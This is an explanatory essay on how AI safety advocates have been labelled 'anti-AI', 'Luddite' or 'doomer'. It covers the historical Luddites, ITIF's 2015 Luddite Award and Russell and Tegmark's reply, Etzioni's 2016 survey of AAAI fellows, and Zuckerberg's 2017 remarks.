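# Calling AI safety advocates "anti-AI": the charge, its uses and the replies

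## Reducing AI's risks and opposing AI: the positions and the claims that merge them

In July 2017, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that anyone "arguing against AI" was arguing against safer cars (World Economic Forum, *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI*, 2017).

Safety advocacy is work or argument that aims to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI), from technical research to rules, slower development or a halt to some systems. Opposition to AI is the view that society should reject or roll back AI as a whole, rather than a particular system, use or pace of development. Investors, executives and politicians have often described safety advocates as opponents of AI, but whether that is accurate depends on what a given advocate wants to stop. Their names for these advocates include Luddite, "decel" (for decelerationist) and doomer, a mostly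 pejorative term for someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Despite the label, most doomers come from AI companies, academia or both, according to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, a guide to the dispute by the news agency AFP.

### What people who worry about AI ask for

Technical safety research does not require anyone to stop building AI. Researchers work on what *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) calls the control problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want. AI developers are best placed to use the results.

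Rules for developers go further. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses, such as social scoring, requires risk management and human oversight for systems in public infrastructure, and does not restrict video games or spam filters (Rumage, 2025, *Anti-AI Explained*). In 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, sponsored a bill that would class AI systems as products, so that people could sue when a system harms them (The New York Times, *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*).

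Other advocates want companies to build the same technology more slowly. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a worldwide slowdown in September 2026. A temporary pause is a stronger demand, though its best-known version was narrow. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to pause training for at least six months, but only of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

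Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and a pause on advanced development until the United States has a federal regulator. The protest group Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Rejecting all AI goes further than any of these demands, because it would include spam filters, chatbots and the software that reads medical scans.

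The label "anti-AI" is fair for someone who rejects the technology as such. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence are a harder case. They can accept every AI system now on sale, so calling them "against AI" rather than "against superintelligence" overstates their view. But Stop AI also states on its website that "AI is dangerous and AI safety is an illusion", and calling the group anti-AI because of that statement would not be unfair. Supporting a six-month pause on the largest models, a liability law or a research programme is not grounds for the label.

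Some writers use "anti-AI" much more loosely. Rumage, in the trade publication Built In, defines it as opposition to the training, deployment or usage of AI tools. He counts novelists who sue over pirated books, campaigners against autonomous weapons and researchers who document racial bias in facial recognition as part of the anti-AI movement. His examples include the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which ended with a contract that forbids studios to replace writers with generative AI but lets writers use AI if the studio consents. Near the end, Rumage grants that people may object to how companies train and use AI without opposing the technology. By that distinction, many of the people he includes in the movement would not be anti-AI.

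### Five claims

A speaker who infers "she is against AI" from "she wants AI to be safer" usually relies on one of five claims, often without stating it.

| Claim | An invented example | What the speaker would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitude claim:** people who warn about AI fear or dislike technology | "She wants chatbots tested because computers frighten her." | Fear or dislike of technology in her own words and conduct |
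| **Benefits claim:** to speak of AI's risks is to deny or argue against its benefits | "He worries about bioweapons, so he can't care about new medicines." | That he denies the benefits or argues for giving them up |
| **Effect claim:** warnings hold AI back, whatever the person who warns intends | "She means well, but her speeches will cost us ten years of progress." | That her warnings cause a delay, and how long it lasts |
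| **Association claim:** people who warn about AI belong with some other disliked group or cause | "Half the people at his rally think vaccines are poison." | A real tie between him and the group, beyond one shared opinion |
| **Motive claim:** warnings serve a hidden interest, such as money, power or shutting out competitors | "Her firm can afford the licence and her rivals can't." | That the interest, and not her belief, accounts for the warning |

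The attitude claim and the benefits claim are about what a person believes, so the person's own record is usually enough to settle them. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a group that wants a treaty to halt the development of large AI models until governments have safety rules in place. He told Rumage that society should be asking how it will distribute the benefits, so he evidently expects some. Zuckerberg made the benefits claim in 2017, when he went within a few sentences from discussing people who wanted to slow AI down to discussing people who were against it. A more careful critic would grant that the advocate values the benefits but argue that the advocate's policy will lose them anyway, thereby switching to the effect claim.

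The effect claim is an empirical claim about consequences, and it is harder to answer because people who give warnings cannot rebut it by showing that they are sincere. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, says that safety rules threaten small companies that cannot afford to comply. Zuckerberg has more recently warned that rules which slow American releases would give China the lead. Both describe effects that someone could in principle measure. But a critic who wants to condemn the warnings has to show both that the rules cause delay and that the delay does more harm than it prevents.

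Warnings about AI don't necessarily slow its development. OpenAI's backers founded it in part because they feared what Google would do with the technology, and Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic because he thought it took the dangers too lightly. Justen points out in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the man who did most to warn the world of extinction from AI also helped to launch Google DeepMind. (Justen discloses that a major funder of AI safety work pays for the centre that employs him.) Alarm about AI has therefore helped to create three of the leading AI companies.

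The association claim and the motive claim are about the speaker, not about whether the risk is real. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, make both claims. AFP reports that they speak of a well-financed doomsday "cult" and accuse doomers of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Even if both claims were true, an AI system might still help someone make a pathogen, and only evidence about the system could show whether it would.

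Critics of the AI industry also use the association claim. According to Bristow and colleagues, some researchers in AI ethics have traced all concern about uncontrollable AI to eugenics, and the reply is that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who propose it believe.

Bristow and colleagues list what technology companies gain from talk of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such talk makes their products look powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and can lead to burdensome rules that protect large firms from smaller ones. But benefiting from such talk does not prove that the benefit motivates it. Bristow and colleagues also think well-meaning academics can promote corporate interests without intending to, though they withhold the identity of the source they cite for this. The accelerationists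 have interests too, since they make their fortunes on the technology's success, as AFP notes. An interest on either side is a good reason to check the argument with someone who does not share that interest.

### The Luddites

"Luddite" is the oldest of the insults, and people who use it today are generally making the attitude claim. The first Luddites were English textile workers. In March 1811 framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-worked frames, tried to negotiate higher wages and an end to "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn together from pieces of wide cloth. When talks with the hosiers failed, the knitters smashed 63 frames at the village of Arnold and some two hundred more over the next three weeks. The total had passed eight hundred by 1812, according to Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking*. The knitters objected specifically to the wide frames that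 produced the shoddy material and to the employment of "colts", workers without a proper apprenticeship, as Murray State University explains. In a declaration of 1 January 1812, which the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* reproduces, they claimed a right under royal charter to destroy frames that made goods in a "fraudulent and deceitful manner". In Lancashire the rioters attacked steam looms, and in Yorkshire they attacked machines for finishing woollen cloth. Luddites also sent petitions and held public protests, as The National Archives' *Record revealed* recounts. The government sent 12,000 troops, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* puts the number of alleged Luddites hanged at sixty to seventy, while NPR's *Get with the times* mentions only several.

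The word "Luddite" comes from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who was supposed to have broken his frame with a hammer and who probably never existed. England's governing circles saw the movement as blind resistance to progress, and the word kept that meaning. In 1959 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites", as Rough Type's *Pynchon and the Badass Luddites* recalls, and in 2026 David Friedberg, an investor who advises the White House, dismissed the idea that AI will destroy jobs as a Luddite one. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a history of the rebellion and calls himself a Luddite, told NPR that prosecutors and business interests gave the word this sense, and that the workers hated "the way the machinery was being used", not the machinery itself. History Revealed's *Your guide to the Luddite movement* disagrees, saying they wanted to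 get rid of the machines that were taking their jobs. Merchant's reading fits Nottinghamshire, where the knitters worked frames for a living and singled out one kind, better than Yorkshire, where the machines did away with the croppers' craft and the croppers could hardly have objected only to how they were used. Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024) describes earlier weavers who refused even to advise an inventor because they could see that he meant to automate their work. On either reading, the Luddites fought particular machines in their own trades, not technology in general. Stening's *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports that some young Americans have reclaimed the name, including a New York group called the Luddite Club.

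### More than two camps

The modern use of "Luddite" divides people into supporters and opponents of machines. Bristow and colleagues object to a different division, among people who worry about AI. This stereotype separates "Ethics" researchers, who study bias, discrimination and other harms that AI already does, from "Alignment" researchers, who fear that a future system will escape human control. The pause letter of March 2023 made this disagreement public. Some of its sharpest critics were researchers who also worked to reduce AI's harms, but they thought the letter drew attention away from present dangers and towards speculative ones.

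According to the paper, people in Alignment generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while people in Ethics think this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. But both groups believe that technology companies fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies. Individuals also hold combinations of opinions that fit neither stereotype. People who agree on whether AI will soon do most paid work may disagree on whether companies should release their models openly, or on whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic. The paper adds security specialists, open-source developers, libertarians, accelerationists and others to the list of groups, and notes that the political left and right each include people who accept the danger of uncontrollable AI and people who dismiss it.

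The paper uses examples and the logic of the positions, with no survey, so it shows that people can hold mixed views but not how many do. The logic is enough to show the problem with the phrase "anti-AI", which groups researchers who have dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" with researchers who expect such models to lead to machines beyond human control. These two groups disagree about nearly everything to do with the technology's power. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, would be hard to place in either. He told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that AI may transform the world on the scale of electricity, but over decades rather than within a year or two, and that he was glad people were doing research on existential threats.

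In mid-September 2026, after Amodei's call for a slowdown, The New York Times sorted nineteen executives, investors and politicians by what they wanted. It put only Amodei under "slow down". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, had "shifted" and now agreed with Amodei about the pace, though they were still building AI. The middle group was Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google, and Zuckerberg with his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the industry's chips, wanted to speed up, as did the investors David Sacks, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Among the politicians, Sanders, Hawley, Durbin, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, and the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, wanted regulation. President Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, did not.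 The newspaper did not describe any of the nineteen as wanting to get rid of AI. Sanders came closest, since he wanted a moratorium on new data centres as well as a ban on superintelligence.

Several of these people would fit under another heading. The Standard published AFP's guide in the same weeks, and AFP put Altman's company in the cautious middle. Wang, whom the Times also placed in the middle, co-wrote a strategy paper that treats superintelligence as the most precarious technology since the nuclear bomb. Thune wants a "light touch" and guardrails against only the gravest threats. Johnson, whom the newspaper placed on the opposite side from Thune, says the risks are rising but Congress should not legislate in haste.

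## The 2015 Luddite Award and the researchers' reply

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think-tank that argues for policies that speed up innovation, gives an annual Luddite Award for obstructing technology. In January 2016 it gave the award to people who had warned about AI, and singled out Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The first award, for 2014, went by public vote to several states that had blocked Tesla, which Musk runs, from selling cars directly to customers (ITIF 2015).

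### The open letters of January and July 2015

Journalists and the researchers concerned took ITIF's complaint to be about two open letters that the Future of Life Institute had helped to organise. The January letter followed the institute's conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Its signatories wrote that the "potential benefits are huge" and that the eradication of disease and poverty was not unfathomable. They wanted more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter, online as the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), contains no request to slow, limit or stop anything, and its only hint of danger is the phrase "potential pitfalls".

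More than 70 scientists had signed the letter by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The institute's count eventually reached 11,251 signatures. The signatories included DeepMind's three founders, the neural-network researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also signed, though by 2026 he was among the executives who wanted faster AI development. Musk signed and then gave $10 million for research grants on the same theme, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. But the letter was so mild that signing it is poor evidence of what anyone thought about human extinction.

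The July letter did ask for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", because its signatories feared a military AI arms race. They also wrote that AI "has great potential to benefit humanity in many ways". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, announced the letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. According to Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the time of the announcement, including 14 current or past presidents of the field's professional bodies. Stop Killer Robots (2015) reproduced a later count by the institute of 20,171 signatories, 2,981 of them researchers in the field.

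Between the two letters, on 30 June, ITIF held a panel on whether superintelligent computers threaten humanity. Its president, Robert Atkinson, sat on it with Russell, two other academics and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation. McQuinn (2015) gave ITIF's own account in *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* Atkinson agreed that researchers should already be working on safety precautions for future systems, but warned that dwelling too much on "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or provoke a backlash that would halt progress. This was his main argument, and he had made it to Russell in person six months before the nominations.

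### The nominations

ITIF announced ten nominees on 21 December 2015 and opened an online poll. Under the heading of people "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", ITIF (2015) named Musk and Hawking. A separate nomination went to advocates of a ban on "killer robots", with Hawking again and the linguist Noam Chomsky as examples. The other eight were:

- Vermont and other states, for limiting automatic licence-plate readers
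- Europe, China and others, for favouring taxi drivers over car-sharing passengers
- the American paper industry, for opposing electronic labels
- California's governor, for vetoing radio tags in driving licences
- Wyoming, for "effectively outlawing citizen science"
- the Federal Communications Commission, for limiting broadband innovation
- the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically improved food
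- Ohio and other states, for banning red-light cameras

In its summary of the accompanying report, ITIF (2015) presented all ten as cases of "neo-Luddism in action" and claimed that neo-Luddites want "a world that is largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". This is a sweeping claim about people's attitudes, and a state that limits licence-plate readers may simply want to protect its drivers' privacy. Price (2015), in *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, quoted a more modest ITIF definition of a Luddite, "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". Supporters of the weapons ban arguably fit that definition, since they wanted to keep one kind of machine off the battlefield, but signing the January letter is not enough to make someone fit either definition.

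In the report, Atkinson wrote that "paranoia about evil machines" had been around for more than 200 years and that the past year's films, such as *Ex Machina* and *Terminator: Genisys*, had kept it going. He attributed the same fear to Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* he summarised as a prediction that machines will "seek to enslave or exterminate us". He thought people were right to marvel at existing technology, such as IBM's question-answering system Watson or a thermostat that learns, but that anyone who expected such devices to become smart enough to take over the world had misunderstood them. He allowed that people could debate whether machines would ever be fully autonomous, but said it "should not be debatable" that any such future was "more like a century than a decade" away, so he considered it premature to worry.

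He also argued that talk of doom made it harder for the public, policymakers and scientists to support AI research. If it continued, he said, it could "dry up funding", except for work on "how to control, rather than enable AI". The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) quotes his explanation that no legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". According to Silicon UK, ITIF said useful applications would suffer, such as better search results and more accurate medical diagnosis.

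In arguing against the weapons ban, Atkinson said that robots could replace soldiers and so reduce the risk to them, and that designers might program the weapons to engage only known enemy combatants, which could mean fewer civilian deaths. Gizmodo Australia accepted the point about soldiers but found it hard to believe that machines could tell combatants from civilians, and added that the enemy would eventually build such weapons too. This disagreement is about the weapons' effects, and neither side's argument depends on the word "Luddite".

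### Russell and Tegmark's reply

Three days after the nominations, Russell and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, answered ITIF's claims one at a time in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015).

The researchers rejected the charge that supporters of beneficial AI were Luddites and "AI detractors". They replied that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the two letters, including many of the leading experts in universities and companies. They noted that ITIF had also attacked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Musk, whose company SpaceX had just landed a rocket. By implication, they argued, it had also attacked Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, and Norbert Wiener, the founder of control theory, because both had pointed out that superhuman machines could be a problem for humanity. If all these people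 were Luddites, they wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning".

This refutes the claim that the researchers were hostile to AI. People who spend their careers building a technology do not usually hate it, and ITIF offered no evidence that these researchers did. The signatures are less useful against the rest of ITIF's case. Atkinson was complaining about apocalyptic talk, such as Hawking's warning to the BBC that thinking machines could "spell the end of the human race". The January letter contains no such talk, so a researcher could sign it and still object to Hawking's warning. Eminent computer scientists can also frighten legislators as easily as anyone else, perhaps more easily.

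On autonomous weapons, Russell and Tegmark compared the signatories with the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. Those bans had not stopped biology and chemistry from flourishing. They also had not harmed American security, a point President Richard Nixon made when he proposed the Biological Weapons Convention. The comparison is a good answer to the fear that a ban would damage AI as a field, since it gives two precedents. It doesn't address Atkinson's suggestion that robots might spare soldiers and civilians, because nobody had claimed that biological weapons such as anthrax would do so.

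They also accused Atkinson of appearing to suggest, as he had on the panel, that researchers should hide potential risks to humanity rather than lose funding. That is somewhat harsher than McQuinn's account of the panel, in which Atkinson objected to harping on the threats "too much". But he never said how much would be acceptable, and to follow his advice, a scientist who believed in the danger would have had to say less than she believed.

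ITIF had treated long-term safety research as unnecessary. Russell and Tegmark said that Atkinson gave no argument for this beyond a misrepresentation of Bostrom, and they called his talk of machines becoming self-aware a red herring. Russell had explained on the panel that he worried people would find it hard to give a machine the right goals, and a machine can pursue the wrong goal without being self-aware. On what should not be debatable, they replied that scientific questions are debatable by definition, and that researchers' estimates for the arrival of superhuman AI ranged from "never to not very far off". McQuinn reported that estimates on ITIF's own panel also varied widely, from 5 to 150 years.

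Russell and Tegmark argued that even if the machines were many decades away, the hardest questions might take decades to answer, so it was prudent to start. Atkinson was badly placed to object that nobody can usefully study the safety of machines whose design is still unknown, because he had agreed in June that the work should be happening now. Against his claim about effects, they argued that a lack of safety research could itself slow AI down, because local failures of control could dent public confidence. They gave the example of the "Flash Crash", a sudden plunge in share prices that they treated as a failure of this kind.

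The researchers denied that they wanted to hold anything back, writing that the movement's goal was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation". That was accurate in 2015, since the January signatories had asked for more research and the July signatories for a ban on one military use. In March 2023, however, Tegmark's institute asked for a six-month pause, and Musk and Bengio signed the request, as Fortune (2023) reported. The request does not show that the 2015 statement was insincere, but the statement no longer described what the institute wanted.

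### "Aid and comfort"

On 19 January 2016, ITIF announced that the AI "alarmists" had won its open online poll with 27 percent of the vote. That is a clear lead among ten candidates, but nearly three-quarters of voters chose another candidate, and ITIF did not give the number of votes.

In the announcement, ITIF quoted Atkinson on Musk and Hawking: "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." He called them pioneers of science and technology but accused them of having "given aid and comfort to an increasingly pervasive neo-Luddite impulse" by demonising AI in the popular imagination. The phrase "aid and comfort" comes from the definition of treason in the United States Constitution, where it describes help to the enemy.

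He then credited Musk's spending, saying it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in advancing AI research, "including research to ensure that AI is safe". But he said that when Musk made inflammatory comments about "summoning the demon", Musk's earlier description of building AI, "it takes us two steps back". He argued that such remarks would spook policymakers and the public into withdrawing their support.

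This is entirely an effect claim, and it could be true of a speaker who loves technology. Yet the award is named after people who broke machines, and ITIF had defined modern Luddites by their wish to foil progress. ITIF said that two of the winners were not Luddites, then gave them the Luddite Award anyway. It is impossible to tell whether Russell and Tegmark's reply prompted the concession, but ITIF gave up the part of the charge that their reply had answered best.

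Bolton's (2016) report for The Independent on the award, *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, gave the label more prominence than the concession. In the headline, the two men win "Luddite of the Year", and the line beneath it adds that ITIF did not think they really were Luddites.

### Other critics of the award

Several commentators defended Musk's record much as Russell and Tegmark had. Maynard (2015), in *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite*, noted that SpaceX had landed its rocket on the day of the nomination. VentureBeat thought that grouping Musk with Ned Ludd only showed how extreme the American faith in technology had become. In April, WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* (2016) mocked the idea that Musk was a small-minded foe of progress. These replies count against the attitude claim, which Atkinson had by then withdrawn for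 Musk and Hawking, but they don't show that the two men's warnings did no harm.

Gizmodo Australia objected only to the two nominations that concerned AI, arguing that people should be able to warn of such dangers "without the fear of being branded a Luddite". It thought most of the others made sense, though it had a reservation about radio tags and privacy.

The most thorough attack was *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a post on the blog of Ubiquity, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. It compared the prize with the Golden Fleece Awards, with which Senator William Proxmire ridiculed wasteful public spending every month from 1975 to 1988. Proxmire often targeted government-funded research projects. According to Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, fear of public humiliation discouraged the risk-taking that discovery depends on. If Catmull is right, ITIF had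 adopted a method that held innovation back.

The writer objected mainly to the premise that innovation is always good. He pointed out that criminal networks innovate too, and asked whether supporters of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, or of the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals, were "all mere Luddites". He had some sympathy for ITIF, because he regarded many alarms about vaccines and genetically modified food as bogus. But he argued that the honest response to a distorted worry is to point out the error rather than "smear all skeptics or critics with a derogatory label".

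He did not keep to this standard himself. He remarked that Atkinson had, to his knowledge, made no substantive contribution to science or technology, which has no bearing on whether Atkinson was right. He also suggested that ITIF was "perhaps" trying to please the handful of technology companies that provide most of its money, but offered no evidence of this motive beyond the funding. He did not mention that Atkinson had said Musk and Hawking were not Luddites.

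### The prediction about funding

ITIF's announcement also warned that panic could forestall progress by "discouraging more robust public and private investment". Russell and Tegmark replied that AI had instead received more investment than ever before over the previous two years, as debate about beneficial AI heated up. Their best example was OpenAI, which Musk and others had founded that same month as a non-profit with a commitment of $1 billion. The Kurzweil Library noted that ITIF had left it out.

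OpenAI's history counts against ITIF's theory, because Musk funded it partly out of fear of AI. It also counts against the idea that money for controlling AI would crowd out money for building it. Besides Musk's $10 million, Russell and Tegmark could point to $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation for research on keeping AI beneficial. Together the two gifts came to a fortieth of what OpenAI's backers had promised, and OpenAI went on to build some of the most capable systems in the world.

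If Atkinson was predicting that alarm would lead to a shortage of money for AI, he was wrong. Over the next decade, the warnings grew louder and more scientists joined in, but investment rose far above its 2015 level. By the mid-2020s, the largest technology companies were each spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, largely to train and run AI.

Atkinson could still say that investment would have grown faster without the alarm. Neither the boom nor Russell and Tegmark's figures refute that, because a rising total shows only that warnings and growth can happen together. To settle it, we would need to know what investors would have spent if Musk and Hawking had said nothing. The boom is also weak evidence about whether legislators held back for fear of being the godfather of catastrophe, because most of the new money came from companies. But Atkinson's phrase was "dry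 up", and a slightly slower boom is a much smaller harm, too small to justify asking scientists to keep quiet about a danger they believe in.

ITIF later put more weight on government policy. In June 2016, *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths* (Atkinson, 2016) urged policymakers to avoid slowing AI and to support its development and use. By February 2019, ITIF (2019) was objecting to current and proposed policies that were "too focused on preventing hypothetical worst-case scenarios" and would slow innovation and adoption. This is a better claim about effects than the one behind the award, because a rule can delay a product directly and an economist can try to measure the delay. But the same announcement divided the debate into people who want to enable innovation and people who want to "slow or stop it". The January 2015 signatories do not belong in the second group, because they had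 asked for more research so that AI would do what people want. ITIF's description of the first group leaves out that concern.

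## The dispute among AI researchers, 2016 to 2019

Russell and Tegmark answered ITIF largely by listing the experts on their side. That reply was less effective against Oren Etzioni, himself a computer scientist, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. According to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the institute in 2014 to concentrate on AI's benefits and to counter the message that AI could threaten humanity. Etzioni thought that people who spread this message were afraid of new technology and forgot what AI could do for them.

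### Fear of technology and forgotten benefits

In his October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell quotes Etzioni as saying, "At the rise of every technology innovation, people have been scared." Etzioni's examples range from the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms to people who now fear killer robots. He explained that when we don't know what a technology will do to our livelihoods, "our fearful minds fill in the details". Russell does not say where the passage first appeared. He treats it as an accusation of Luddism against Musk and Hawking, although the quoted lines contain neither man's name nor the word "Luddite".

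Etzioni had criticized both men before. In December 2014 he published an essay against what his university department called their fear-mongering. In the extracts in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he traces the worry to "our fears of becoming irrelevant in the world". He added that society could lose life-saving advances if unjustified fears led it to constrain AI. He was therefore making both an attitude claim and an effect claim.

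The historical argument was already common. Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015) attributed it to technologists and economists, who said that people have long feared technology and that new machines have created more jobs than they destroyed. This is some reason to be calm about employment, but it doesn't show whether people could control a machine more intelligent than they are, because nobody has ever built one. Etzioni's explanation also doesn't fit the Nottinghamshire Luddites, who already knew what the wide frames were doing to their trade.

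Etzioni made his other complaint in a September 2016 article in MIT Technology Review, where he wrote that "doom-and-gloom predictions often fail to consider the potential benefits of AI", such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Russell paraphrases this as the claim that to mention risks is to deny the benefits, which is stronger than what Etzioni wrote. Etzioni said that the pessimists often leave the benefits out, which a reader can check by looking at their predictions.

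Bostrom, Etzioni's chief target, had considered the benefits of AI. Dafoe and Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* predicts "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment" if people learn to control AI. Hawking had considered the benefits too. Etzioni himself reported Hawking's view that AI would be either the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity, in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology (Etzioni, 2017).

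In the same lecture, Etzioni raised the threat to jobs, said that the change seemed faster than any before it, and then felt the need to add, "I'm not a Luddite." He rejected a moratorium because China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and he thought it would be dangerous for the United States to slow down. But he also wanted every AI system to have an "impregnable" off switch, the people who make and operate AI to be legally responsible for it, and software to be required to disclose that it is not human. Three months earlier, he had told Discover, in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, that AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". He more or less reconciled the two positions by proposing to regulate AI's applications but not research. Some of his proposals were safety advocacy, which a less generous critic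 could have called fear.

### The 2016 poll of AI researchers

Etzioni also wanted to show that experts were not worried. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are elected for long and significant contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the single question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when the fellows thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty of them, or 41 percent, answered.

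| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni presented these answers in MIT Technology Review as evidence that few of "the people who should really know" believe AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that 25 years is "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so anyone who expected superintelligence later than that could not consider it a threat.

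Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat, and people can believe that a danger is both distant and serious. Russell was himself an example, having ticked "more than 25 years" in the poll. Bostrom also expected superintelligence later than many of the experts he had surveyed, and he had written that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that the headline could as easily have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

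That mock headline also overstates the result, since expecting something is different from thinking it inevitable. But the objection is correct, and the wording of the question alone proves it. The answers don't show how many of the 54 fellows in the largest group were worried, or even whether a given fellow expected superintelligence in 2045 or 2500.

Bostrom, by contrast, had asked about consequences. According to Dafoe and Russell, he surveyed the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe for humanity. This is better evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that most of them feared extinction, because "on balance bad" covers much milder outcomes and a respondent who put the chance at 15 percent thought a bad result unlikely. Dafoe was not neutral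 between Bostrom and Etzioni, since the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran, described Dafoe as one of its research associates. The institute also reported that the two surveys had produced similar results on timing.

Etzioni responded beneath the reply on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He agreed that scientists should avoid personal attacks and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He defended the poll as "unique data" and left other differences for time to settle. He did not answer the objection that he had never asked about a threat.

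Etzioni had already described the poll loosely in October, when he told Scientific American that he had asked the fellows when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense". The question was actually about something much smarter than the best human brains, which a researcher could easily expect to come decades later. In the same interview he said it was "absolutely" possible that AI would spell doom for the human race over a thousand years or the indefinite future. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of fifty or a hundred years. Despite his headline, he accepted that there was a risk, but he disagreed with Russell about how soon it deserved attention.

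### Zuckerberg and Musk, July 2017

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was an existential threat. He asked for regulation before the harm occurred, because "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late", as Discover quoted him. On 23 July, during a live video, a viewer asked Zuckerberg a question that mentioned an interview in which Musk had called AI his largest fear (The Next Web, 2017). Zuckerberg replied that he did not understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that he thought it "pretty irresponsible".

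The remark that Russell later quoted comes from the same session. According to Fox News, Zuckerberg led up to it by saying that AI was already helping doctors diagnose disease and that self-driving cars would be safer than human drivers. He granted that technology can do harm and that people "need to be careful" about how they build it, but said he had a hard time understanding why anyone would want to slow the process down. He then said, "If you're arguing against AI, then you're arguing against safer cars," and added that such people were also arguing against better diagnosis of the sick.

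Zuckerberg did not name Musk, but the viewer had, and Musk was an especially unsuitable target for this sentence because his company Tesla was building self-driving cars. The previous autumn, he had announced a plan to commit fully to them. Etzioni was warier of such cars than Musk. He told Scientific American that he was "not a big fan" of vehicles without a steering wheel or brake pedal, because he knew how limited computer vision was, and he thought a human driver and an automated system would be safer together than either alone. By Zuckerberg's reasoning, Etzioni would have been arguing against safer cars, even though he was trying to make cars safer.

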